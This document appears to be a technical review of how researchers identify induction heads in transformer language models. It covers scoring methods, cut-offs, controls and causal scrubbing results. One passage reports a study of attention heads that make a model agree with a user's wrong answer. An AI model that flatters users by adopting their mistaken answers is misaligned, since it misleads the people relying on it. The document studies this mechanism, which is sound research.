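The same study found 25 heads specific to speech and 25 specific to text, using a different test. It ranked the heads on prompts that asked the model to turn text into speech, took the top 50 for each type of token, and counted a head as specific if it appeared on only one list. A head ranked 49th on one list and 51st on the other would count as specific, so the figures do not show that 50 heads respond to only one type of token.

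On random text, Llama-2-7B generally scored higher than SpiritLM. The authors suggest that SpiritLM's additional training on speech may have weakened induction, but say this needs checking.

### Settings that a study should report

Scores are hard to compare across studies, even for closely related models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, while Bajaj and colleagues report a mean of 0.34 over all the heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Bajaj and colleagues use common words, which might raise the scores, but they also use much longer blocks, which should lower the scores of most heads. The test sequence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, which is another reason to think that their printed formula omits a step.

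To make such a comparison possible, a study needs to report:

- whether a start token came before the first block, and which token it was;
- the vocabulary, any frequency cut-offs, and whether tokens could repeat within a block;
- the length of the block and the total number of copies;
- which earlier copies counted as targets, and how the calculation combined them;
- the number of random sequences, which ranges from 5 to 100 among the studies that use the 4% cut.

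Short descriptions of the test sequence often omit details needed to reproduce the scores. For example, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) specifies a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and an average over four random seeds, but not how many copies of the sequence are used.

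## Whether a matching head also copies, and by what mechanism

The induction score is computed only from the attention pattern, so a head that raises the probability of the token it attends to can get the same score as one that lowers it. Olsson and colleagues therefore measured copying with a different calculation on a different input.

### The copying score of 2022

The input for the copying test is one unrepeated block of 25 random tokens. Olsson and colleagues score each head in five steps and average the results over 10 blocks.

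1. They take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally applies after its last layer to produce logits. This gives the head's direct effect on the logit of every vocabulary entry.
2. They subtract the mean effect, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
3. They set all negative values to zero.
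4. They divide the value for the attended token by the total for all tokens in the block.
5. They rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has four entries, all of them in the block, and the head puts its full attention on "Oslo". The mean effect is 1.

| Token | Direct effect on logit | Mean subtracted | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo (attended) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
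| lamp | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| seven | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| green | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The attended token's share is 4/5, or 0.8. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a copying score of 0.6.

The paper's rescaling step is unclear. Olsson and colleagues give the range of the unscaled ratio as 0 to 0.5, but a share of a total runs from 0 to 1. The upper limit would be 0.5 if their denominator counted the attended token twice, once on its own and once in the total. The ratio in the example would then be 4/9 and the score 0.78. The two readings give the same score at the ends of the scale but different scores in between.

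Under either reading, a head that scores 0 is already copying a good deal. If a head's output is unrelated to the token it attends to, that token gets about one twenty-fifth of the total, and the score is around −0.9.

Setting negative values to zero also hides the difference between lowering a token's logit and not raising it. The head in the example would score −1 if it lowered the logit of "Oslo" by 5. It would get the same score if it left "Oslo" unchanged and raised only "lamp", because "Oslo" would then fall below the mean.

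The score also excludes tokens outside the block. A head that attends to "temple" and mainly promotes the German "Tempel" can still score high if it raises "temple" more than the other tokens in the block. This matters because copying is not always exact. In the two-layer models that Adam Scherlis's group examined, the induction heads copied tokens but also somewhat promoted words of similar meaning.

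The block does not repeat in this test, so an induction head has nothing to match. Such heads tend to put their unused attention on the first position, which holds an ordinary token here because the test has no start token. An induction head's copying score may therefore depend heavily on what it does with that one token.

Despite these problems, the copying score agrees with a measure computed from the weights in small attention-only models. A head's value and output matrices, combined with the embedding and unembedding matrices, determine how attending to each token changes every logit. Olsson and colleagues divided the sum of this combined matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive. They report that this ratio correlates well with the copying score, but show only a scatterplot, with no coefficient.

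### How the matching and copying scores relate

Olsson and colleagues found that heads with higher matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, in both small and large models. The relationship was strongest among the heads that matched best, and the distribution was sharper in the small models. They again give no coefficients. For models with more than 100 heads, they plotted a sample that favoured heads with high matching scores, so the plots cannot show how common each combination of scores is across the model.

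Copying is much more common than matching. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, which has 64 layers. A small group had high matching scores, all from about layer 31 upwards. More heads had high copying scores, mostly in layer 41 or later. A good matching head is therefore likely to copy, but most copying heads are not induction heads.

The two scores can rank heads differently even when both are positive. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model:

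| Head | Matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying head | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Pattern-matching head | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Translation head | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The literal copying head has the lowest matching score and the highest copying score. The translation head, which helps the model translate between English, French and German, has the lowest copying score, 0.20. That score still means the attended token received 60% of the total increase within the block, or 43% if the denominator counted that token twice, compared with 4% by chance. The translation head therefore copies random tokens to a considerable extent, which fits the paper's description of it as an induction head.

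In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads with high matching scores and negative copying scores. They call these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and don't count them as induction heads. The name suggests that these heads lower the probability of the token they find. If so, they would counteract the induction heads, and removing them would make the model copy more. A negative copying score doesn't prove this, because a head that only fails to promote the attended token also gets one. A test would have to record whether the head raises or lowers that token's probability.

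### Effects that pass through later layers

The copying score measures a head's effect on the logits as if no later layers existed, but later layers can transform what the head writes. The translation head is in layer 7 of 40, so 33 layers follow it. If it wrote the meaning of the next word in a form that had little direct effect on the logits, and a later MLP turned this into a prediction, the head would score low even though the copying depended on it.

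Olsson and colleagues offer this explanation for the translation head as a guess, which they did not test. On translated sentences, the head sometimes attended to the right word without directly raising the logit of the right prediction, although its direct effect was helpful overall. The OPT-66B results are compatible with the explanation, since some heads in layers 31 to 40 match prefixes while most strong copying heads are in later layers.

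However, a head's layer is not a reliable guide to the strength of its direct effect. The pattern-matching head has a copying score of 0.69. The paper's table puts it in layer 8, only one layer after the translation head, but the accompanying text puts it in layer 26. If the table is right, a head that early can have a strong direct effect.

Indirect effects can be large, as research on a different behaviour shows. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found ten early heads that carry the user's opinion, all with direct copying scores near zero on repeated random tokens. When they replaced the outputs of the four most influential heads with those from a prompt without the opinion, the share of wrong answers that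 followed the user fell from 100% to 13.5%.

These ten heads must affect the answer through later layers. Applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream showed no preference for any answer until layer 17, after the layers that contain them. The heads do not score high on prefix matching, so they are not induction heads that the copying test missed. But they show that a head with almost no direct copying effect can strongly influence a model's answer.

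To include indirect effects, a researcher has to change the head's output and observe the model's final prediction. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, did this with a method called activation patching:

1. They run the model on a random sequence that begins to repeat, stopping just before the token they want the model to copy, and save each head's output at the last position.
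2. They replace the first copy with different random tokens, so that the correct continuation no longer appears in the prompt.
3. They run the model on this altered prompt, but give one head its saved output at the last position.
4. They record how much the probability of the original continuation rises, and average this over many sequences.

The token copying score includes everything later layers do with the head's output. It largely leaves out previous-token heads, even though the induction circuit depends on them, because they do their essential work at positions in the first copy.

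### Whether matching alone is enough

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, identifies induction heads by their matching scores alone. They argue that high matching scores are specific to induction heads, while less relevant heads also tend to copy.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale* ranked the heads in OPT-66B by their importance for 14 language tasks, then removed them in stages, starting with the least important. The model kept much of its total matching score after losing the first 20% of heads, and the total dropped sharply only after 40% were gone. But the total copying score fell quickly from the start, so even heads that contributed little to the tasks could copy.

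These results are a good reason not to identify induction heads by copying alone, but they do not show that matching heads copy. Using the matching score alone assumes that they do. The OPT-66B study itself treats a head as a plausible induction head only if it both matches and copies. Heads with high matching scores and negative copying scores also count against the assumption, though Olsson and colleagues found few of them.

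Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge in a footnote that the matching score is a proxy, and that confirming a true induction head requires analyzing its mechanism. When they prevented the selected heads from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt, the model's performance fell. This shows that the model uses what the heads read at those positions, but it doesn't show whether the heads copy those tokens or use them in some other way.

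Chen and colleagues required both matching and copying when they checked whether their opinion heads were ordinary induction heads. Only 7 of the model's 1,024 heads were in the top 5% on both scores. About 51 heads were in the top 5% for matching, so roughly 44 of those were outside the top 5% for copying. Some of those 44 may still copy, either less strongly than the top 5% or through later layers.

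Their copying score differs from the 2022 version. They measure the head's direct effect on the token that should come next in the repeated sequence, in standard deviations from its average effect on 512 random tokens that are not in the sequence. Zero means no special effect, and a negative score means that the head lowers the correct token relative to the others. This makes the score better suited to finding anti-copying heads. However, a head cannot copy a token it does not attend to, so the copying score also depends on where the head attends and is partly linked to the matching score by design.

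The patching experiments provide the most direct evidence on how well matching predicts copying. In Llama-2-7B, Feucht and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between a head's matching score and its token copying score, so a linear relationship with matching accounts for about 40% of the variation in copying among heads. They also found statistically significant correlations in Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, although they describe the scatterplots as quite noisy.

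The matching score used here differs slightly from the standard one because it multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This reduces the weight of positions such as the start token, where a head may place much of its attention but read very little. Using ordinary attention weights could give a different correlation. The patching score is also limited, because restoring one head may have little effect if several heads must act together to change the prediction. Some of the disagreement between the scores may therefore come from the copying measure.

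Matching alone is enough to list candidate heads and to compare a group of high-scoring heads with a random group. It is weak evidence for claims about an individual head, or for the claim that a group affects the model by copying. Testing the selected heads for copying would take little compute, because the top 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B, one of the groups that Crosbie and Shutova removed, contains only about 31 heads.

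### Two routes to the same attention pattern

A head that passes both tests behaves like an induction head, but the scores do not show how it finds the right token. In the standard circuit, a previous-token head moves each token's identity into the key at the next position.

Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call "pointer arithmetic". It works with positions instead of token identities. Suppose token A appears at positions 7 and 30, and B is at position 8.

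1. At position 30, an earlier head attends to the previous A and copies its position embedding, the vector that encodes "position 7", into the residual stream.
2. The induction head turns this into a query for the next position, 8.
3. The key at position 8 contains that position's own embedding, so the query matches it and the head attends to B.

This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the induction head's query. The attention pattern and induction score can both be identical to those of the standard circuit. The route is available in GPT-2 because that model adds position embeddings to the residual stream. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not store position in the residual stream. The two routes may coexist in GPT-2 small, since it has previous-token heads in the layers before its induction heads.

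Removing the outputs of earlier attention heads throughout the first copy could distinguish the two routes. This should disrupt the standard circuit, in which the earlier head writes its information at positions in the first copy. It should leave the pointer route largely intact, because there the earlier head writes at positions in the second copy.

The induction score does not distinguish the standard route from the pointer route, which matters for studies that go on to look for the rest of the circuit. A researcher who assumes the standard route will look for previous-token heads, but the pointer route depends on heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

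### Checking the score against the weights

Olsson and colleagues checked the mechanism only with the trace described earlier, which they computed for the path from a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head. The matrix W for this path has a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible token before the attended position. Each entry is the amount that pair of tokens adds to the attention score. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, where the two tokens are the same.

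For a vocabulary of three tokens, a head that matches prefixes might have diagonal entries of 3, 2 and 4 and zeros elsewhere, so its trace would be 9. A head that favours particular pairs of different tokens would have its large entries off the diagonal and a trace near 0.

A large trace alone is not sufficient evidence. If all nine entries were 3, the trace would also be 9, but the head would not prefer matching tokens, because the softmax depends only on differences between attention scores. The check also does not rely on weights alone, since the importance it gives each earlier head depends on that head's attention on an example text.

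The trace is most useful alongside the induction score, because the two have different weaknesses. The score shows that a head attends to the right place but not why. The trace points to a possible reason by showing that one particular path favours matching tokens, though it doesn't establish that this path controls the head's attention. The two agree in the small attention-only models, which supports the standard circuit as the explanation for high scores there. Scherlis's group reached the same conclusion by examining two-layer models. They found that the previous-token head moves token information into a separate part of the residual stream, and that the induction head's query and key matrices translate it back for comparison.

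Olsson and colleagues also tracked the trace during training in small models with MLPs, but they did not report it for their full-scale models. Part of the difficulty is the number of paths by which information can reach a head, since it can either skip an earlier layer or pass through one of that layer's heads. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options for each earlier layer. A second-layer head has 13 paths into its query and 13 into its key, or 169 combinations. The trace covers only the 12 in which the query comes straight from the current token and the key passes through one earlier head.

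In the sixth layer of an attention-only model, the same calculation gives about 138 billion combinations, and the trace covers 60 of them. Most of the others may contribute very little, but a low trace no longer rules out prefix matching. The head could be combining information from several earlier heads, or using the pointer route, which the trace leaves out.

MLPs add a further complication because no fixed matrix describes a path through them. The literal copying head is in layer 21 of a 40-layer model, so the current token's representation has passed through 20 MLP blocks before reaching it. The trace would compare raw token embeddings instead of the modified representations that the head uses.

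## Where to draw the line between induction heads and other heads

Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum of matching and copying scores, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, so anyone who counts, removes or compares induction heads has to decide where that subset begins. The decision matters little when a wide gap separates the high scores from the rest, because every cut-off inside the gap selects the same heads. However, they found a sharper division in their small models than in their full-size ones, and most later studies examine larger models.

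### What chance would give

The usual baseline is the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions. The table shows how this baseline varies with the test sequence and how that changes what two possible cut-offs mean, a fixed score of 0.3 and a score 50 times the baseline. The row for four copies assumes that the calculation adds up a query's attention to all its targets.

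| Test sequence | Score from even attention | 0.3 as a multiple of even attention | Score at 50 times even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of 50 tokens | 0.014 | 22 | 0.68 |
| Four copies of 50 tokens | 0.016 | 19 | 0.78 |
| One planted pair in 256 tokens | 0.0039 | 77 | 0.20 |
| Two copies of 1,000 tokens | 0.0007 | 433 | 0.035 |

A head can score well above chance without being an induction head. On two copies of 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.05 is about 70 times what uniform attention would give, but the head still puts 95% of its attention elsewhere. Statistical significance is an even weaker criterion, because each score averages so many attention weights. Fedorchenko and Alumäe, for example, use 49 queries in each of 40 sequences, or 1,960 weights per head, so even a slight preference for the target would be statistically significant.

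Some heads also score well without singling out the target. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between the earlier copy of the current token, the token before that copy and the token after it, which is the target. It would score 0.33, about 25 times the baseline for a 50-token block. Averaging the diagonals on either side of the induction stripe would reveal such a head.

Uniform attention is also a poor model of idle heads, because many of them put most of their attention on the start token and almost none on the target, so they score below the baseline. Chen and colleagues give their matching score a null value of zero. That is correct for a head that never attends to the target, but uniform attention would score 0.014 on their two copies of 50 tokens.

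A baseline can also come from the model itself. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measures heads' attention to randomly chosen positions, using 500 draws per model, and treats the 99th percentile as a noise floor. In Pythia 1B, 25.8% of heads exceed this floor in their attention to the induction target, compared with 4.7% in OLMo 1B, another open model of similar size. The share is 27.3% in OLMoE, a related model that uses only part of its network for each token.

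Xu finds that these shares vary with how strongly the model's heads favour the first position, rather than with model size. This is plausibly because a random position receives almost no attention when most heads attend mostly to the first position, so a head can exceed the floor with only a little attention on the target. A high share of heads above the floor is therefore weak evidence that a model has many induction heads.

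### Fixed cut-offs and top shares

A fixed cut-off is easy to interpret: a head that scores 0.3 puts 30% of its attention on the targets on average. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B reach 0.3, with scores as high as 0.98. The test used four copies, so a plain average over every matching entry could not have produced a score of 0.98. Anyone applying the same cut-off would need to know how the calculation combined attention across the targets.

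Crosbie and Shutova use the 0.3 cut-off only to describe the scores. They select heads for removal by taking the top 1% and the top 3%, which is about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B, their other model. In Llama-3-8B, the top 3% and the 0.3 cut-off select roughly the same heads, but this may not hold in other models.

The two rules behave differently when a model has unusually few or many induction heads. A fixed cut-off can select any number of heads, including none, which is the correct result for the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues, where induction heads never form. A top share always selects some heads, provided the model is large enough for the share to come to at least one. Because it selects the same number at every training snapshot, it cannot show when induction heads first appear.

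Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, of which only 8 match strongly. Taking the top 3% selects 31 heads, so the group includes 23 weaker ones, and any effect of removing the group may come partly from them. If 100 heads match strongly, the same rule leaves 69 of them in place. These may compensate for the removed heads, which would make induction look less important than it is.

Counting a top share of heads as induction heads uses only the order of the scores, so it still works when two studies scale their scores differently. A fixed cut-off does not carry over between tests, since a head that scores above 0.3 on 50-token blocks may score below it on 1,000-token blocks. Setting the cut-off as a multiple of even attention overcorrects, since 50 times even attention is a score of 0.68 on the short test but only 0.035 on the long one.

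### The top ten heads in speech recognition

Fedorchenko and Alumäe select a fixed number of heads and compare them with random heads from the same layers. They study SLAM-ASR, a type of speech recogniser in which a speech encoder turns audio into vectors and a small network, called a projector, converts these vectors into inputs for a language model. The language model, already trained on text, then writes the transcript. Training the recogniser changes only the projector.

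The researchers suspected that induction heads make this possible. The speech vectors for each word would serve as its first occurrence, and the word in the transcript as its second. After the model wrote one word, an induction head would attend to the speech for the next word. To test this, they scored every head on repeated random text tokens and prevented the ten highest-scoring heads from attending to the speech. As a control, they did the same to ten random sets of ten other heads from the same layers.

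The table shows the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and inserted words as a percentage of the words spoken. The ranges cover three training runs of the projector.

| Language model | Ten heads as share of all heads | Error rate, intact | Top ten blocked | Random ten blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 4.8% | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.5% | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
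| Ministral 3-3B | 1.2% | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

In every model, removing the top ten heads does more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. Comparing models is harder because ten heads are a different share of the total in each. The damage is greatest in Gemma, where that share is largest, and smallest in Ministral, where it is smallest. Gemma may depend more on induction, or it may have been damaged more because it lost a larger share of its attention heads. Removing the same share of heads from each model would help separate these explanations.

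The same study uses a different rule in a later experiment, which amplifies the outputs of high-scoring heads to improve transcription of noisy audio. It selects the top 3% of heads, which is 20 in Llama, 6 in Gemma (down from 10) and 25 in Ministral (up from 10). Amplification slightly lowered the average error rate in Llama and Ministral but not in Gemma, the model that blocking had damaged most. This contrast is hard to interpret because the groups of heads differ.

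The study doesn't report the scores of the selected heads, so a reader can't tell whether the tenth head in each model is a strong induction head or a weak one that scored higher than the rest. The study also ranked heads by how much the recogniser's loss rose when each one could no longer attend to the speech. The selected heads made up 33% to 40% of the top 3% on this ranking, compared with 4% to 9% for random heads from the same layers. Most of the heads that mattered most individually were therefore not among those selected for high scores.

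### Percentiles on two scores

Chen and colleagues found seven heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that rank in the top 5% for both matching and copying. Seven is not a reliable count of the model's induction heads, because the top-5% rule largely determines the result. About 51 of the model's 1,024 heads pass on each score, however high or low the scores are. Even if the model had 100 strong induction heads, the rule would count at most about 51. If the two rankings were unrelated, between two and three heads would pass both by chance, and if they agreed perfectly, all 51 would pass. The number seven therefore measures how far the rankings agree near the top.

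Such a strict rule is cautious when a study claims that certain heads are induction heads, because few other heads will pass it. Chen and colleagues instead use it to argue that the ten heads carrying a user's opinion are not induction heads, and for that claim it is not cautious. None of the ten passes, but ten heads chosen at random would also all fail about 93% of the time. The opinion heads' near-zero copying scores are better evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion than their failure to pass both cut-offs.

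### One model under seven rules

Different rules can give very different counts of induction heads even when they rank the heads the same way. Xu plants one pair of tokens A B in a 256-token sequence of filler, repeats A later, and divides each head's attention to B by the amount B would get if attention were spread evenly. If the second A is the last token, the even share is 1/255, so a ratio of 50 corresponds to an attention weight of 0.20.

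The table applies seven rules to the 128 heads of Pythia 1B. The counts for the noise floor and the three ratios come from Xu's results, and the other three counts follow from the number of heads.

| Rule | Attention weight required | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|
| Above Xu's noise floor | not reported | 33 |
| At least 10 times even attention | 0.04 | 11 |
| Ten highest heads | none | 10 |
| At least 30 times even attention | 0.12 | 6 |
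| Top 3% | none | 4 |
| At least 50 times even attention | 0.20 | 3 |
| Top 1% | none | 1 |

None of these rules derives its cut-off from the definition of an induction head. Xu comes closest to a justification by asking how many heads the model needs in order to copy. In Pythia 410M, removing all heads with a ratio of at least 50 reduced performance on the planted pairs to zero, so Xu adopted 50 as the default. A later check on three larger models showed that the best value varies:

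- In Pythia 1B, the three heads above 50 accounted for 94% of the effect, and Xu considers the full group to be the six heads above 30.
- In OLMo 1B, two heads with ratios of at least 100 were enough.
- In OLMoE, the effect levelled off at four heads, with cut-offs between 30 and 50.

These percentages are based on very few successes. Baseline performance in the check was 4.05% for Pythia 1B, 1.00% for OLMo 1B and 4.80% for OLMoE. If these figures are accuracies on Xu's full batch of 2,000 sequences, the intact models completed about 81, 20 and 96 pairs correctly. The 6% of the effect missing in Pythia 1B would then be about five sequences, too few to choose between a cut-off of 30 and one of 50.

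Choosing a cut-off by its effect also risks circular reasoning. If a researcher keeps adding heads to the group until removing it stops the model from copying, the selection guarantees that effect, so it is not a discovery. A fair test would set the cut-off on one set of sequences or one model and measure the effect on another. Xu partly did this by using the default from Pythia 410M on the larger models.

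Xu also uses different cut-offs for different purposes. A ratio of 2 gives a shortlist for further tests. The shortlist contains 21% to 38% of the heads and misses none with a ratio of 10 or more. Xu then uses a ratio of 50 to decide which heads to call induction heads. Two cut-offs are more sensible than one here, because missing a head is the more serious error in a shortlist, while wrongly including one is more serious in a final claim.

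Labelling each head by its strongest pattern would avoid some of these choices, but it would overlook induction attention in heads that attend more to something else. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token and 0.3 on the induction target would count as a first-token head, although its attention to the target is 77 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly. Xu found that at least 70% of heads in Pythia 410M and the larger models fall into the first-token category, so in these models he ranks all heads by their attention to the target.

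### Published means that do not fit

A cut-off from one study is useful in another only if the two studies' scores are comparable. Bajaj and colleagues' means and standard deviations for eight models suggest that scores are often not comparable.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.31 ± 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
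| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.45 ± 0.14 | 0.48 ± 0.13 |

The paper does not state what the means are taken over. They are most naturally read as averages over all the heads in each model, because the plots show one score per head and the text says that most heads have similar scores. If so, at least 39% of the heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B must score 0.3 or more, however the scores are distributed. Crosbie and Shutova found about 3% in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model.

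The gap is too large for a few high-scoring heads to explain. If 3% of the heads scored 0.98 and the rest scored just under 0.3, the mean would be only 0.32.

Averaging over only the strongest heads would raise the means, but that explanation conflicts with the statement that most heads score alike. The paper doesn't confirm either this explanation or the missing rescaling step suggested earlier, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. A cut-off of 0.3 would classify at least 94% of the heads in the base version of Mistral as induction heads.

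A mean would be a poor summary even if its calculation were clear. A model with 31 heads at 0.8 has almost the same mean as one with 62 heads at 0.4, if all the other heads score about 0.01. A plot of every score in descending order distinguishes the two models, shows whether there is a gap between high and low scores, and lets readers choose their own cut-off.

### Testing the cut-off and the controls

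When there is no clear gap, a study can repeat its main analysis with several cut-offs. Bajaj and colleagues' results for the base version of Gemma-2-9b show why this matters. For their 500-word recall test, the table gives the probability of the word that had followed the repeated word in the list, which was 0.071 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Highest-scoring heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
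| 10 | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.037 |

Gemma-2-9b has 672 heads, so a top-3% rule would remove 20. A researcher who removed only those 20 would conclude that high-scoring heads matter no more than random ones, but one who removed 30 would conclude that they matter far more. The results for random heads also rise and fall as the group grows, so a single random group of each size would be an unreliable control.

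Larger groups raise other problems. The sweep by Bajaj and colleagues goes up to 300 heads, which is 45% of this model. They draw the random heads from the 372 outside the top 300, so the largest random group contains most of those 372. In three of the four base models, the reported probabilities are also identical for 150 and 250 heads, and for 200 and 300 heads, whether the heads are high-scoring or random. This is hard to explain if each step removed another 50 heads.

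Random heads also need to come from the same layers as the induction heads. In the attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads form in the last layer, whereas in their models with 24 and 40 layers, most form before the halfway point. Random heads drawn from the whole model would therefore differ from the induction heads in depth as well as in score. This can distort the comparison in either direction, since removing a head in an early layer may disrupt many later computations.

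Crosbie and Shutova avoid this by matching the number of heads in each layer. If three of their selected heads are in layer 24, they also remove three random heads from layer 24, and they average the results over three random selections. Bajaj and colleagues do not mention matching by layer. Xu matches by layer and also removes every head in the affected layers, which shows how much of the total effect the selected heads account for.

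Even when the random heads are matched to the selected heads by layer, the comparison can be too easy. Many random heads may attend mostly to the start token and contribute almost nothing, so removing them would do little harm whatever the selected heads do. A stricter control uses heads that are active on the task. Fedorchenko and Alumäe compared the high-scoring heads with the heads that put the most attention on the speech. Attention peaked on the word being transcribed for 64% to 76% of tokens in the high-scoring heads, compared with 45% to 56% in the control heads. The high-scoring heads therefore differ in where they attend within the speech, not only in how much attention they give it.

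## What high-scoring heads do on natural text

When a block of distinct random tokens repeats, each token in the second copy has appeared exactly once before, and the token that followed it then always follows it again. Natural text is seldom this predictable. A common word may have dozens of earlier successors, most exact repeats last only a few tokens, and often no earlier occurrence helps predict the next token.

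The opening of the Harry Potter novel, which Olsson and colleagues used as sample text, contains the words "the Potters had a small son". By then "a" has already appeared six times, followed by "firm", "big", "very", "small", "secret" and "sister". A head that matches only the current token and divides its attention equally puts one sixth of it on "small". Matching "had a" leaves two candidates, "small" and "secret", and the more recent one, "secret", is wrong. Choosing correctly requires an inexact match between "the Potters" and "the Dursleys", the other family in the story, who also "had a small son". In the next sentence "a" comes before "child", which hasn't appeared earlier in the passage, so the induction rule can only predict wrong words.

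On prose, a head therefore has to handle tokens with several earlier matches and tokens with none. The standard score doesn't test either case, because each scored query has a single target and the average leaves out the first copy of the random sequence, where nothing matches.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* measures where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels. About 60% of the attention falls on "sinks", positions such as the start token that receive attention a head does not use. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention over the 64 most recent tokens raised the loss more than removing the head did, so having sinks for unused attention appears to matter.

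Averaged over every head in the model, only 1.7% of non-sink attention goes to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Most of these heads have functions other than induction. One head in layer 18 puts 51% of its non-sink attention on tokens that follow an earlier match. The count also misses some induction because it treats every line break as a sink, even where induction would direct attention to one.

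### How much exact matching explains

In Adam Scherlis's test of idealised attention patterns at Redwood Research, exact matching recovered about 65% of the loss difference for an induction head, and two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Since the rule already allows the head to attend to the first token, the remainder probably has other causes, such as longer matches, inexact matches or an uneven division of attention among several candidates. The test replaced only the attention pattern and did not change what the head had learned to copy from the attended position.

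Redwood later examined induction heads with a stricter method called causal scrubbing. An explanation of a model component implies that some of the component's inputs matter and others do not. The researchers replace the inputs that supposedly do not matter with those from a different, randomly chosen text and run the model again. If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change.

They applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, in which they had identified two induction heads by inspecting attention patterns. The textbook circuit makes three claims about these heads:

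- the query depends only on the current token;
- the key depends only on what the previous-token head has copied from the position before;
- the value depends only on the attended token.

The researchers tested these claims on web text, at tokens after which induction usually predicts better than simple word-pair statistics. Giving the two heads a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. These values are implausibly low for average per-token losses in so small a model, so they are probably on another scale, but this does not affect the ratios. The table shows how much of the increase each explanation recovered when applied to the query, key or value alone, and to all three together.

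| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, using their average attention to the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. As 1, with queries and keys drawing on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, with four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
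| 4. As 2, with three first-layer heads treated in queries as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook account fails most clearly for the query, since the current token alone recovers only 51%. Using the last three tokens recovers more, which fits the evidence that induction heads match more than one token.

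The third explanation recovers the most but is not very informative, because it leaves four heads unexplained. Three of these heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. In the first layer, every copy of a token supplies the same information, so the fourth explanation can treat these heads as if they attended only to the current position.

The fifth adds exceptions for the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token in prose. In "I've", for example, it partly skips the apostrophe and attends to "I".

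The 65% and 35% figures are compatible. Scherlis's test fixes where the head attends, while causal scrubbing restricts the information that determines its attention and output. A head can attend to the position the textbook rule predicts while using information the textbook circuit leaves out.

*Causal scrubbing*, a technical appendix to Redwood's description of the method, warns that the percentage of loss recovered can exceed 100% or fall below zero. It is therefore not very meaningful as a fraction, and a result of 35% does not mean that the textbook circuit explains 35% of the heads' behaviour. The choice of tokens also favours induction, and the researchers report lower percentages when they evaluate every token. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Variengien, who did interpretability research at Redwood for six months, leaves open whether the textbook account is "mostly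 true but missing details" or covers only a small part of what the heads do.

### Choosing among earlier successors

A head can choose among several matches by preferring the longest, and this preference was common in Mistral. In 107 heads, a single-token match drew at least three times the head's usual attention at that distance. Of these heads, 101 gave longer matches at least 1.5 times as much attention as single-token matches.

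Most of the increase in attention comes from matching a second token. The layer-18 head gives a position about 21 times its usual attention after a one-token match, 176 times after a two-token match and 147 times after a longer one. At "the Potters had a", a head like this should give little attention to four of the six candidates.

Match length does not explain every choice the heads make. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* also compared 16 heads that read distant text with a rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest exact match. The heads and the rule picked the same occurrence only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads' choice was right and the rule's was wrong. In about 80% of those cases, the token before the occurrence the heads chose did not match the token before the current one. In one case, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant" by attending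 to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier.

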